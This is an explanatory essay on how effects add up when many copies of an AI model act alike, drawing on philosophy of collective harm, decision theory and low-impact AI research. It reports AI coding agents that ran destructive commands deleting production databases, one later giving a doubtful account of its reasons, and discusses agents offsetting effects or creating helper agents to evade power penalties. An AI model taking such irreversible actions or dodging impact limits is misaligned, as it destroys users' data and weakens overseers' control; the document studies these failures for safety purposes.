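The model that makes the retry edit at one company may be working at thousands of others at the same time, and its copies will often make similar choices when they get the same kind of task. An effect too small to matter at one company could then matter a great deal in total. Philosophers have long argued about a human version of this problem, in which a single vote, car journey or purchase seems to change nothing but millions of them change a lot.

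### A thousand harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

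Parfit thinks each torturer is still acting just as wrongly. If imperceptible pain counts, each torturer causes as much suffering as before, by adding about a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims.

Parfit uses a case about thirst to argue that pain can get better or worse imperceptibly. A thousand wounded men lie in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice once he is getting a tenth of a pint. If unnoticeable amounts never relieve thirst, 101 pints are no better than 100, 102 are no better than 101, and so on up to 1,000. A man who drinks a whole pint would then be no better off than a man who drinks a tenth of one, which is absurd.

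So either imperceptible benefits are real, or "no better than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Parfit argues that even in the second case, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He preferred this explanation in 1984 because it was less controversial. But in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took it back and claimed that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does.

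Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that the torturers' case is possible. If someone asks the victim "Are you in pain?" after every turn of the switch, the answer must change from no to yes at some point, so at least one turn makes a perceptible difference. Hedden's argument in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* doesn't require a perceptible difference. Two states can differ in how painful they are even if the victim can't tell them apart, just as two objects can differ in temperature when a thermometer gives the same reading for both.

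Software seldom raises this puzzle, because its effects can usually be counted. When the database is healthy, the retry edit adds one attempt per thousand requests. Nobody will notice, but over a billion requests the edit adds a million attempts.

Parfit makes a similar argument about small chances. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not if you design nuclear reactors and every component has that chance of causing a catastrophe each day. One hundred reactors with 1,000 components each would cause a catastrophe every ten days on average.

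### One chance in 25

Parfit shows that you can misjudge the effect of one act if you divide the total effect by the number of acts. Suppose four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and four are already on their way. You could join them, or you could save ten other people by yourself. The miners will live either way, so if you join, you save no one and the ten die. But if you divide the hundred lives among five rescuers, your share is 20, which makes joining look better than saving ten.

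Kagan argues that the average is nevertheless the right figure in many cases where one act seems to make no difference. His example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher doesn't react to each sale but orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

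The arithmetic is the same as for the spare parts that came in crates of 100. Kagan then corrects one detail by pointing out that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them, even the 50th, had stayed away. If exactly 75 people buy one, each of them made a difference, because without any one of them the butcher would have ordered two crates instead of three. For someone who has no idea what the total will be, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is again 1 in 25.

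The result depends on your not knowing how many others are buying. Kagan accepts that if you knew for certain that 66 other people were buying chickens today, your purchase would not change the number ordered.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that people often know enough to tell that the expected effect of one act is smaller than the average effect per act. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Buying one shirt would add one shirt to the expected print run only if the buyer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of pushing sales over 18,000. Sales never come near 18,000, so the real chance is far lower.

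How much lower depends on what one believes about unusual months. If sales follow a normal distribution with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect of buying a shirt is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. If there is also a 1% chance of an abnormal month, in which sales could be anything from 10,000 to 30,000, the expected effect rises to about 0.0025 shirts. That is still far below 1 but about 40,000 times as large as before, and nearly all of it comes from months unlike any Richard has seen.

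Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Unsold meat goes to dog-food makers, and ranchers absorb bad prices by feeding their cattle less, so in his view one purchase almost certainly has no effect on how many animals are raised. Hedden replies that such buffers move the thresholds without removing them. When thresholds are further apart, crossing one usually has a larger effect, which makes up for the smaller chance of crossing it. Everyone knows that buffers exist, but hardly anyone knows where the thresholds lie, so a real shopper is closer to Kagan's customer than to someone who knows all about Richard's sales. Hedden also points out that lower profits this year can reduce investment in later years.

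Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, asks how much the buffers would have to reduce the effect before it stopped mattering. A factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks. Even if buying one caused only a twentieth of a chicken to be raised, the purchase would cause about two days of suffering, which he thinks obviously outweighs the pleasure of a meal.

Hedden and Budolfson agree that no general proof settles such cases, because the answer depends on what the agent knows. A coding agent may know from monitoring that a database never runs above 30% of its capacity, in which case one more request an hour has almost no expected effect. The agent usually knows much less about services owned by other companies, so Hedden's reply is more convincing there.

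### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects an assumption that Kagan and Budolfson share. In a summary of her work in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) argues that some acts can help to bring about an outcome even though they have no chance of changing it. Many people vote because they think their vote makes some progress towards electing a candidate, even though they don't expect it to decide the result, and she thinks they are right. But not every contribution helps. Parfit imagines a latecomer who pours a pint into a water cart that is already full, so that a pint overflows.

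Others say that you should add your pint of water because that is doing your part in a joint effort, whether or not it helps. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects that adding water is doing your part only if it is of some use to the effort. If expressing solidarity is enough to count as doing your part, you could keep your water and hold up a banner instead.

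Her account explains why there can be a reason to act, but not how strong that reason is. An agent weighing a slightly slower website against a slightly higher load on a shared server needs some idea of how large each effect is. Nefsky's view of what people owe is more useful here. She argues that people have a duty to avoid driving or flying enough of the time, not on every occasion, so whether someone has met it has to be judged from their pattern of choices rather than from one journey.

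### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

When a model makes the same kind of choice many times, its mistakes may be independent or shared. Let an error be the difference between an act's real effect and the effect that the agent expected. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, the typical size of their total after n acts is √n. If every act also has a small bias b in the same direction, the biases add up to b × n. For a bias of 0.001:

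| Number of acts | Typical total of the random errors | Total of the biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The accumulated bias is far too small to see among the random errors after 100 acts, but after 100 million acts it is ten times as large as their typical total.

Errors can also be shared without having a known direction, for example when every copy relies on the same mistaken belief about how databases behave. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of the total is

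√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If 100 million acts each have an effect with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of one in a million between them is enough to raise the standard deviation of their total effect from 10,000 to about 100,000. Nobody would find such a weak correlation by comparing a few hundred pairs of decisions.

(Cancelling in the total doesn't help the people affected. If an agent overcharges one customer by $1 and undercharges another by $1, the company breaks even, but the first customer is still out of pocket.)

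Human engineers share errors too, since thousands of them may copy the same bad example from a tutorial. Copies of one model share far more, because they have the same weights, the numbers learned in training. Using models from several companies should reduce this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models guessing evenly among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

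Those were errors in answering test questions, not in predicting what actions do. Lin's tests on Scratch programs are more relevant. The seven models made 412 wrong predictions about whether an event would occur, and in all but two of them the model missed an event that did occur. The test was small, but errors that nearly all go in the same direction will add up. Using a second model to check the first would have caught few of them.

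### What a single copy is choosing

A copy of a model could count only the effects of its own act, or it could ask which rule would be best for every copy in the same situation. The two approaches often agree. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a copy that must choose between retrying at one layer and retrying at three, and the extra layers add one percentage point to each company's yearly chance of a long outage. If every copy retries at three layers, there will be about 100 extra outages a year, and almost certainly at least 70. But the benefits of the extra layers are also 10,000 times as large as at one company, so whichever option is better for one company is better for all of them.

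A copy can judge a small act by that act's own effect, or by the total effect of all copies following the same rule. The two approaches give different answers if the copy rounds small effects down to zero. Ignoring a harm of 0.001 units is a trivial mistake when one agent does it once, but when copies do it 100 million times, the ignored harm adds up to 100,000 units. Thinking about the rule is a good way to avoid this mistake, although a copy that counted its own small effect correctly would reach the same answer.

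Anthropic recommends something similar in the constitution for its Claude models, a January 2026 document describing how it wants them to behave. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and consider which response would be the best policy towards all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others, while others are harmless enough to fulfil even if most senders have bad intentions. The constitution also notes that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

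For a single request, evaluating a response as a policy gives the same result as multiplying the chance of misuse by the harm. It is more useful when people adapt to the policy. Someone could split a dangerous task into innocent-looking parts and send them to different copies, and a copy that considered only its own part would see nothing wrong.

The best act for one copy can also differ from the best policy for all copies when the effects of their acts interact. Suppose 10,000 copies each work for a different company, and every copy cares equally about all the companies. Each copy can save its company 1 unit by having the company's software download its components from a free public server every time it runs, instead of storing them. The server can handle 5,000 such companies. If more than 5,000 do this, the server fails and each of the 10,000 companies loses 10 units. If every copy chooses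 to download, the companies lose a total of 90,000 units after savings.

Under causal decision theory, a copy should count only what its own act brings about and treat the other copies' choices as given. Downloading gains 1 if nearly all the others download, because the server will fail anyway, and also if hardly any do, because the server is safe. The copy's download breaks the server only if exactly 5,000 others download, in which case it causes a loss of 100,000.

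If every number of other downloads were equally likely, as Kagan assumes about his shoppers, that chance would be 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 10, and the copy should not download. But copies of one model tend to choose alike, so the number will probably be close to 0 or close to 10,000, and almost never exactly 5,000. The expected loss then falls below 1, and under causal decision theory the copy should download. Because the copies are so similar, each one's own effect is negligible, as in Budolfson's cases, but the effect of their shared habit is as large as it can be.

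An agent following evidential decision theory evaluates each act by what it should expect to happen, given that it chooses that act. If a copy expects 99% of the others to choose as it does, its own decision to download is strong evidence that the server will fail, so it should not download.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, supports the same conclusion for a different reason. It treats the agent as choosing the output of a calculation, and every copy that runs that calculation will produce the same output.

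Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree when a correlation comes from something other than a shared calculation. In the earlier example of misleading restart logs, an agent that treated its own decision to restart a service as evidence of trouble might avoid restarting a healthy one. Defenders of evidential decision theory answer that an agent usually knows why it is considering the restart, and that this knowledge removes the correlation. Functional decision theory avoids the problem because the trouble doesn't depend on the agent's calculation, but nobody has worked out in general when two different programs count as running the same calculation. This matters for models from different companies, which aren't copies of each other but may make correlated choices.

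In his 1988 draft, Parfit takes the causal side for people, writing that when one person asks what to do, what the other does is part of the circumstances. He compares cases like the overloaded server to a flat valley, where nobody can reach higher ground alone. His view seems right for strangers who decide separately, but it is more doubtful for copies, because a copy that decides to download and then predicts what the others will do can't reasonably expect them to decide differently.

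The dispute hardly matters for the developer, because training a model does cause the choices of all its copies. Even under causal decision theory, then, the developer should compare policies.

Having each copy download with a probability of 48%, independently of the rest, is better than banning downloads. About 4,800 companies would save 1 unit each, and the server would fail only about three times in 100,000. This resembles Nefsky's duty to refrain enough of the time. The copies would need separate random numbers, because a shared one would make them all download together.

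A policy also has to specify which cases count as alike. "Never add retries" treats all services the same and would lose the 365,000 requests a year that retries save in the earlier example. "Retry at one layer only" is better because it depends on something each copy can check. If copies can't tell certain cases apart, the rule for those cases has to be a compromise. If cases are grouped too narrowly, every copy can treat its own situation as an exception.

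### What pooled records reveal

One copy can't learn from experience that stacked retries double the yearly chance of a long outage from 1% to 2%, because by the earlier calculation that would take about 2,300 years of records for each option. If 5,000 companies use stacked retries and another 5,000 retry at one layer, one year of records is enough. The first group will have about 100 outages and the second about 50, a gap roughly four times as large as chance would normally produce. Detecting a bias of 0.001 among errors of size 1 takes about 16 million acts in each group, which is feasible only for a widely used model.

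This works only if there are two groups. If every copy makes the same edit, the 10,000 companies have 200 outages and nobody can tell that there would otherwise have been 100. Comparing this year with last year helps a little, but traffic and software will have changed as well. Uniformity therefore makes a shared bias hard to find as well as dangerous. Letting some randomly chosen companies keep the old default for a while would solve this. If engineers instead exempted their most fragile systems, the edit could look safe because only robust systems had received it.

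Spillovers can hide an effect even in a properly randomised trial. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 companies download from the public server and 4,000 don't. If the server fails and all 10,000 lose 10, the companies that downloaded do no worse than those that didn't. Detecting the harm would require comparing groups of companies that depend on different servers. With only 20 servers, there would be 20 cases to compare instead of 10,000.

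Other effects never enter the records. The owner of the public server may not be a customer of the model's developer, in which case the developer's logs will not show the outage. The logs also omit harm that appears after logging stops and anything that nobody thought to measure. Measuring more outcomes produces more false alarms. Testing 1,000 unaffected outcomes at the usual 5% significance level will produce about 50.

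Comparing groups also isn't a practical way to detect very rare harms. If an edit raises a company's yearly chance of some disaster from one in a million to two in a million, it would take almost 5,000 years to detect the increase by comparing two groups of 5,000 companies. Someone still has to work out the causal chain for such harms in advance.

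## Ways to act when consequences run past the model

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. By about 11 pm, the agent had deleted the live database of a different site, an online course platform with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how an ordinary clean-up led to the deletion.

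Grigorev managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". The agent had advised him to keep the sites separate, but he used one setup for both to save $5 to $10 a month. He had just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the company's existing resources and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

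While the agent was doing this, he copied his old Terraform folder across so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created the duplicates and deleting them the same way would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. Terraform deleted everything listed in that file, including the database, the network around it and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

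Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. But the agent's stated reasoning also left out the state file, which the clean-up now shared with the live site. Its reasoning was true of the duplicates, but the command deletes whatever the file lists, and the agent had just changed the file. The agent needed to account for what was in the file. Looking further ahead wouldn't have helped, because the harm was only a couple of steps away.

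No agent can represent everything, so it needs a way to act sensibly with an incomplete model. The retry edit is a useful test of the main proposals. Retrying at three layers instead of one adds almost no benefit and, on the earlier guess, raises the yearly chance of a long outage by one percentage point.

### Putting a value on what lies beyond the horizon

An agent that stops its rollouts after H steps can add an estimate of everything that comes later. If r_t is the benefit at step t and V(s_H) is the estimated value of being in state s_H at the horizon, the score of an act is

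r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

where γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later benefits less weight. Chess programs do something similar when they search a few moves ahead and then score the position.

A simulated week of normal traffic looks almost the same with three layers of retries as with one. The horizon value has to account for the difference, an expected loss of 2,500 requests a year. It can do this only if the description of the final state includes how many layers retry. If the description contains just response times and error rates, both versions get the same value. A horizon value can therefore make up for a simulation that ends too early only if the simulation tracks the relevant variables.

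The agent could also subtract a flat charge for effects it hasn't thought of, such as the $5,000 per change to a shared default estimated earlier. This would discourage changes that bring little benefit. But the charge is the same for one layer of retries as for three, so it can't help the agent choose between them.

Discounting makes the distant future count for less and doesn't by itself require an estimate of that future. Suppose the extra layers would save 100 requests during maintenance this week and cause an expected loss of 2,500 requests a year from now. At a discount of 1% a day, the later loss counts as 64 requests, so the agent adds the layers. At 0.1% a day, it counts as 1,735, so the agent leaves them out.

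The right discount rate depends on the chance that a consequence never arrives. If the company has a 0.1% chance each day of replacing the whole system, a discount of 0.1% a day is correct. Being hard to predict doesn't justify discounting a consequence. Nobody can foresee where one ball will land on the Galton board, but moving the release point moves the average landing point by the same distance.

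### Penalising side effects

Another approach is to charge the agent for changing things it wasn't asked to change. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

where u is success at the task, R is the agent's impact on the world and μ sets how much impact counts. The attraction is that nobody has to list every possible harm in advance. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that computing R takes three things: a baseline, meaning a default world to compare with; a measure of deviation from that baseline; and a model that predicts both worlds.

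Victoria Krakovna and colleagues built a measure called relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). If the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state s, the reachability of s from x is γ^N, and it is zero if there is no route. (When chance is involved, it is the highest average of γ^N that the agent can achieve.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

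penalty = (1/number of states) × Σₛ max(reach(baseline → s) − reach(actual → s), 0)

In a simple example, a file has three possible states: in place, renamed or deleted. The agent can rename the file, rename it back or delete it in one step, but can't restore it once it's deleted. With γ = 0.9 and the file in place as the baseline, renaming has a penalty of (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. Deleting has a penalty of (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63.

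Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their measure is how much an act changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

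Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty. Suppose the other goals are fast pages, a database that stays up and free disk space, each worth 100 if the agent does nothing. If stacking retries changes these values to 101, 99 and 100, the penalty is 2/300, or about 0.007.

The goals needn't resemble anything people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated goals made agents cautious while still letting them do their tasks. This is probably because destroying options tends to hurt many goals at once, including the one the designer failed to specify. The tests used gridworlds, tiny artificial worlds made of squares, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could compute such values for a company's systems.

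*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) counts gains in ability against the agent as much as losses, to help avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. It also adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee covers only outcomes that somebody records, which may not include a retry storm a year later.

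Relative reachability gives the retry edit almost no penalty, because the agent can change the digit back in one step. Attainable utility can penalize the edit, but only if one of the goals depends on the database and the agent's model includes the database's load. In Grigorev's case, either measure would have given the destroy command a large penalty if the agent's model had included what the state file listed, and a small one otherwise.

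Both measures also concern what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Armstrong found, in which an agent avoids a penalty on gaining power by creating a second agent that has the power instead.

### When every act affects everything

The simplest penalty would be based on a count, R, of how many things in the world an act changes. But every act changes everything slightly. Typing a different digit moves electrons, which exert minute forces on all other matter, and the differences grow. R is then the same for every act, so subtracting μR lowers all their scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. If the baseline is inaction, only inaction incurs no penalty, so the agent would either do nothing or act as though there were no penalty.

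This fault may stay hidden until the agent improves. In a model with ten variables, one act might change two of them and another nine, so the penalty would work in testing. In a more detailed model, both acts change every variable, so the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. An agent with a better understanding of the world could therefore be less safe.

Armstrong and Levinstein call the problem of universal effects the fundamental challenge for their approach. Their reply is to describe the world coarsely, using millions or billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these quantities match. One version of the penalty is

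R = max over descriptions V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

where X is the event that someone successfully turns the AI on.

Comparing the probabilities of outcomes keeps an action from counting as high impact just because it had chaotic, unpredictable effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and serving apricots instead of biscuits changes the vote and the result. Many other trivial things could have swung the election, and the AI couldn't have predicted that breakfast would. Its choice hardly changed the probability of either result, so its impact counts as low.

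The formula can miss large interference, though. Suppose the description consists of 100 independent tosses of fair coins, and the AI forces 50 of them to land heads. The probability of any one complete description then changes by less than 10⁻¹⁵, because every description was extremely improbable to begin with. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could also work, and total variation distance would rate this interference at almost 1. But if an ordinary act shifts the chances of a billion independent yes/no variables from 50% to 50.01%, the total variation distance is already 0.998, and the penalty is again nearly at its maximum. The long list of variables that makes harm harder to hide can therefore bring back the original objection.

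A short list leaves things out. A list describing the company's website might include hourly traffic, page speed and the monthly bill, none of which changes noticeably on the day of the retry edit. The edit does change the probability of a long outage this year by one percentage point, but the list includes that only if whoever wrote it thought of outages. Even then, an agent judging the edit by a month's figures would see almost nothing.

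Some variables also matter more than others. Naiff and Goel imagine an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that measuring impact requires some knowledge of what people care about, which the approach was meant to make unnecessary.

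Armstrong and Levinstein also consider defining low impact as being undetectable. An ideal observer would receive a growing random sample of facts about the world 50 years later. The larger the sample needed to favour "on" or "off" by ten to one, the lower the AI's impact. This works for effects that vanish, but an effect can be hard to detect and still matter, as with the extra percentage point of outage risk.

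Even with a good measure of impact, somebody has to choose μ, the weight given to impact in the agent's score. One method is to start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next step down may take the agent directly to dangerous behaviour. Suppose the score is benefit minus μ times impact, a careful fix has a benefit of 5 and an impact of 2, and a reckless fix has a benefit of 10 and an impact of 3. Doing nothing scores best when μ is above 3.33 and the reckless fix scores best when μ is below it, so no value of μ makes the agent choose the careful fix.

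### Why doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline

For a side-effect penalty, the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. The starting state of the world is a poor baseline because other people keep changing things, so an agent penalized for every departure from it has a reason to undo its colleagues' work.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. This accounts for changes other people make, but it gives the AI a new incentive to undo its own effects, which Naiff and Goel call offsetting. If retries make the site more reliable and more customers come, the agent could reduce its measured impact by turning some of them away. Some offsetting is useful, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Reversing a change from long ago is more dangerous, because people may have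 made plans that depend on it.

The remaining option is to compare each act with doing nothing from now on. That removes the reason to reverse old changes, but doing nothing can also cause harm. In Naiff and Goel's example, a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers' orders split between two copies.

This baseline also changes as the agent acts. Once the agent has made the retry edit, the default world for its next step includes the edit and any outage the edit will cause. The agent therefore counts the outage only if it predicts the outage when making the edit. If its predictions cover only the following month, it never counts most of the added risk.

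Comparing with inaction can also hide an effect that many agents share. If each of two copies of the model would make the retry edit whenever the other didn't, neither copy's choice makes a difference, so neither has a measured impact, even though the edit still goes ahead. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge more generally that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

In the earlier example, leaving the default at zero loses about 365,000 requests a year that retries would save. An agent penalised for departing from that baseline is therefore penalised for reducing those losses. Doing nothing is often sensible for an agent that understands little, but the agent still needs to compare the expected effects of doing nothing with those of its other options.

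### Preferring reversible acts

If an agent can't predict whether an act will do harm, it can at least prefer acts that it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then report |
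| R2 | A further act reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can restore or make up for what was lost or disclosed | Never act without approval |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime.

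The retry edit easily meets the first two conditions if the company keeps old versions of its files. It fails the third as soon as a retry storm affects a customer. Changing the digit back stops new retries but doesn't recover lost orders or bring back customers who left. It also may not end the overload immediately. The simulated server described earlier could handle only five requests per step above its normal load, so it would need 2,000 steps to clear a backlog of 10,000 even if all retries stopped.

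Undoing an action can also destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, then made another edit to a different paragraph. Undoing the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the file also erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes instead removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge method did not change the file and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added to it, but the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

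Whether an act is reversible can depend on how the agent performs it. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the agent said afterwards it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what it represented at the time. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had used a different interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface too.

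A 48-hour delay is a good defence against deletions, which people usually notice quickly. It would do little about the retry edit, because if a storm comes once every two years on average, the chance of one in the first 48 hours is about 0.3%.

The reliability of the classes depends on the people who assign them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or carry out the recovery. Kang, Cho and colleagues have the same problem with the gate in *POLAR* (2026), which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. They write out by hand how each tool's effects can be reversed, so that others can inspect the assumptions, but grant that this doesn't make the assumptions correct. The command "terraform destroy"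 is hard for any such list to cover, because what it deletes depends on a file.

Whether an action is reversible also doesn't determine how harmful it is. A thank-you email is irreversible and nearly always fine, while a reversible change to a hospital's records could kill a patient before anyone corrects it. An agent that avoided all irreversible actions would never send a message. A preference for reversible actions makes most sense when the options achieve much the same thing, such as archiving a file or deleting it.

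### Asking first

An agent can also hand the decision to someone who knows more. Suppose a question costs $20 of an engineer's time, and the engineer would catch half of all dangerous edits. If a dangerous edit costs $1 million, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above

20 / (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 0.004%

If the agent calculates that chance with its own model, it may get zero, so a record of past surprises is a better guide. In the earlier example, two of 400 changes to shared defaults caused unforeseen million-dollar outages. At that rate, asking about each such change saves $2,500 on average.

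Training can teach agents to ask before acting, but the habit may not carry over to new situations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes training small models to confirm risky actions. A model trained without descriptions of the tools' effects connected the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it on tools it hadn't seen. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request left that unclear.

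People have limited time to answer an agent's questions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules for when an agent must ask for approval to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attacker, the agent would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 of those runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. At that rate, a company with 1,000 runs a day would need about 26 hours of approvals daily if each took one minute, and people who approve that many requests are unlikely to read them all carefully.

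Asking only about the most severe actions would have reduced the 1,904 questions to 1,087. But among 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace to an attacker's instructions, it would have stopped nine, while the full rules stopped all 29. (Eleven of those 29 depended on treating the agent's reading of web pages as a possible leak.)

Grigorev was watching when his agent proposed the destroy command, and he let it proceed. He hadn't noticed that the agent had replaced the state file, so he missed the same step in the chain of consequences as the agent did. A second opinion helps only if the other person knows something the agent doesn't, or checks something the agent hasn't. For the retry edit, the agent would do better to ask the engineer in charge of the database than the one who requested the change. The wording of the question also matters. "May I allow three retries?" is likely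 to get a yes, whereas "Does anything below this service also retry?" could reveal the problem even if the agent doesn't know the answer.

Waiting for an answer also has consequences. If a website is failing at 3 am and nobody will reply until 9 am, the agent has to compare six more hours of failures with the risk of acting alone.

### Acting in small stages

An agent that can't predict an effect can try the act on a small scale, measure what happens and continue only if the results are good. This requires much less foresight, because the agent can observe the effect instead of predicting it. But the trial has to be designed so that the effect can show up in it.

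The company could introduce the retry edit in two ways. It could choose a share of users' requests and apply the edit to them at all three layers, or it could choose the same share of servers separately at each layer. During a complete database failure, the average number of attempts per request would be:

| Share with the edit | Chosen by request | Chosen by server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.63 | 1.09 |
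| 10% | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 32.5 | 15.6 |
| 100% | 64 | 64 |

For a share f, the second column is 1 + 63f and the third is (1 + 3f)³. When the company chooses by server, a 1% trial hides the multiplication almost completely, because only one request in a million passes through an edited server at every layer. When it chooses by request, the 1% group shows all 64 attempts if someone counts that group separately, but an average over the whole site would show only 1.63 attempts.

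The danger doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the trial either. If the database normally runs at 30% of its capacity, the theorem on metastable failures guarantees recovery only while the largest amplification is below 3.33. If the company selects the trial by request, it loses that guarantee once the edit covers 3.7% of requests. A 10% trial therefore lacks the guarantee that a 1% trial has, though both look normal on an ordinary day.

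If the database doesn't fail during the trial, the trial won't produce the figures in the table, so the company has to simulate a failure. It should preferably use a copy of the system, because overloading the real database would cause the kind of outage the test is meant to prevent.

Some acts, such as sending an announcement or deleting the only copy of a file, can't be tried on a small scale first, but a preview can partly replace the trial. Abdelwahab describes a Railway feature that collects changes into a list for the user to review before any of them take effect. A preview helps only if somebody reads it in time. Grigorev let the agent run Terraform's plan and apply it without reading the plan himself, and he noticed the long list of new resources only when Terraform was already creating them. A list of what the destroy command would delete should have included the course platform's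 database. But a preview shows only the direct changes, so a preview of the retry edit would show one changed digit.

Staging also takes time, and it misses effects that are rare, delayed or felt by people outside the trial. A week at each of four stages delays the full benefit of retries by a month. If the harm takes a year to appear, the company will have finished the last stage long before anyone sees it.

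### Choosing between the rules

| Rule | What the agent must know | Main cost | What it still misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value at the horizon | Which features of a state predict later harm | Records or expert judgement to set the values | Differences that the state's description leaves out |
| Discounting | The chance that a consequence never arrives | Real but delayed harm counts for too little if the rate is too high | Distant effects, foreseen or not |
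| Side-effect penalty | A baseline, and the act's effects on chosen variables or goals | Heavy computation and less useful work | Effects outside those variables or after the period it predicts |
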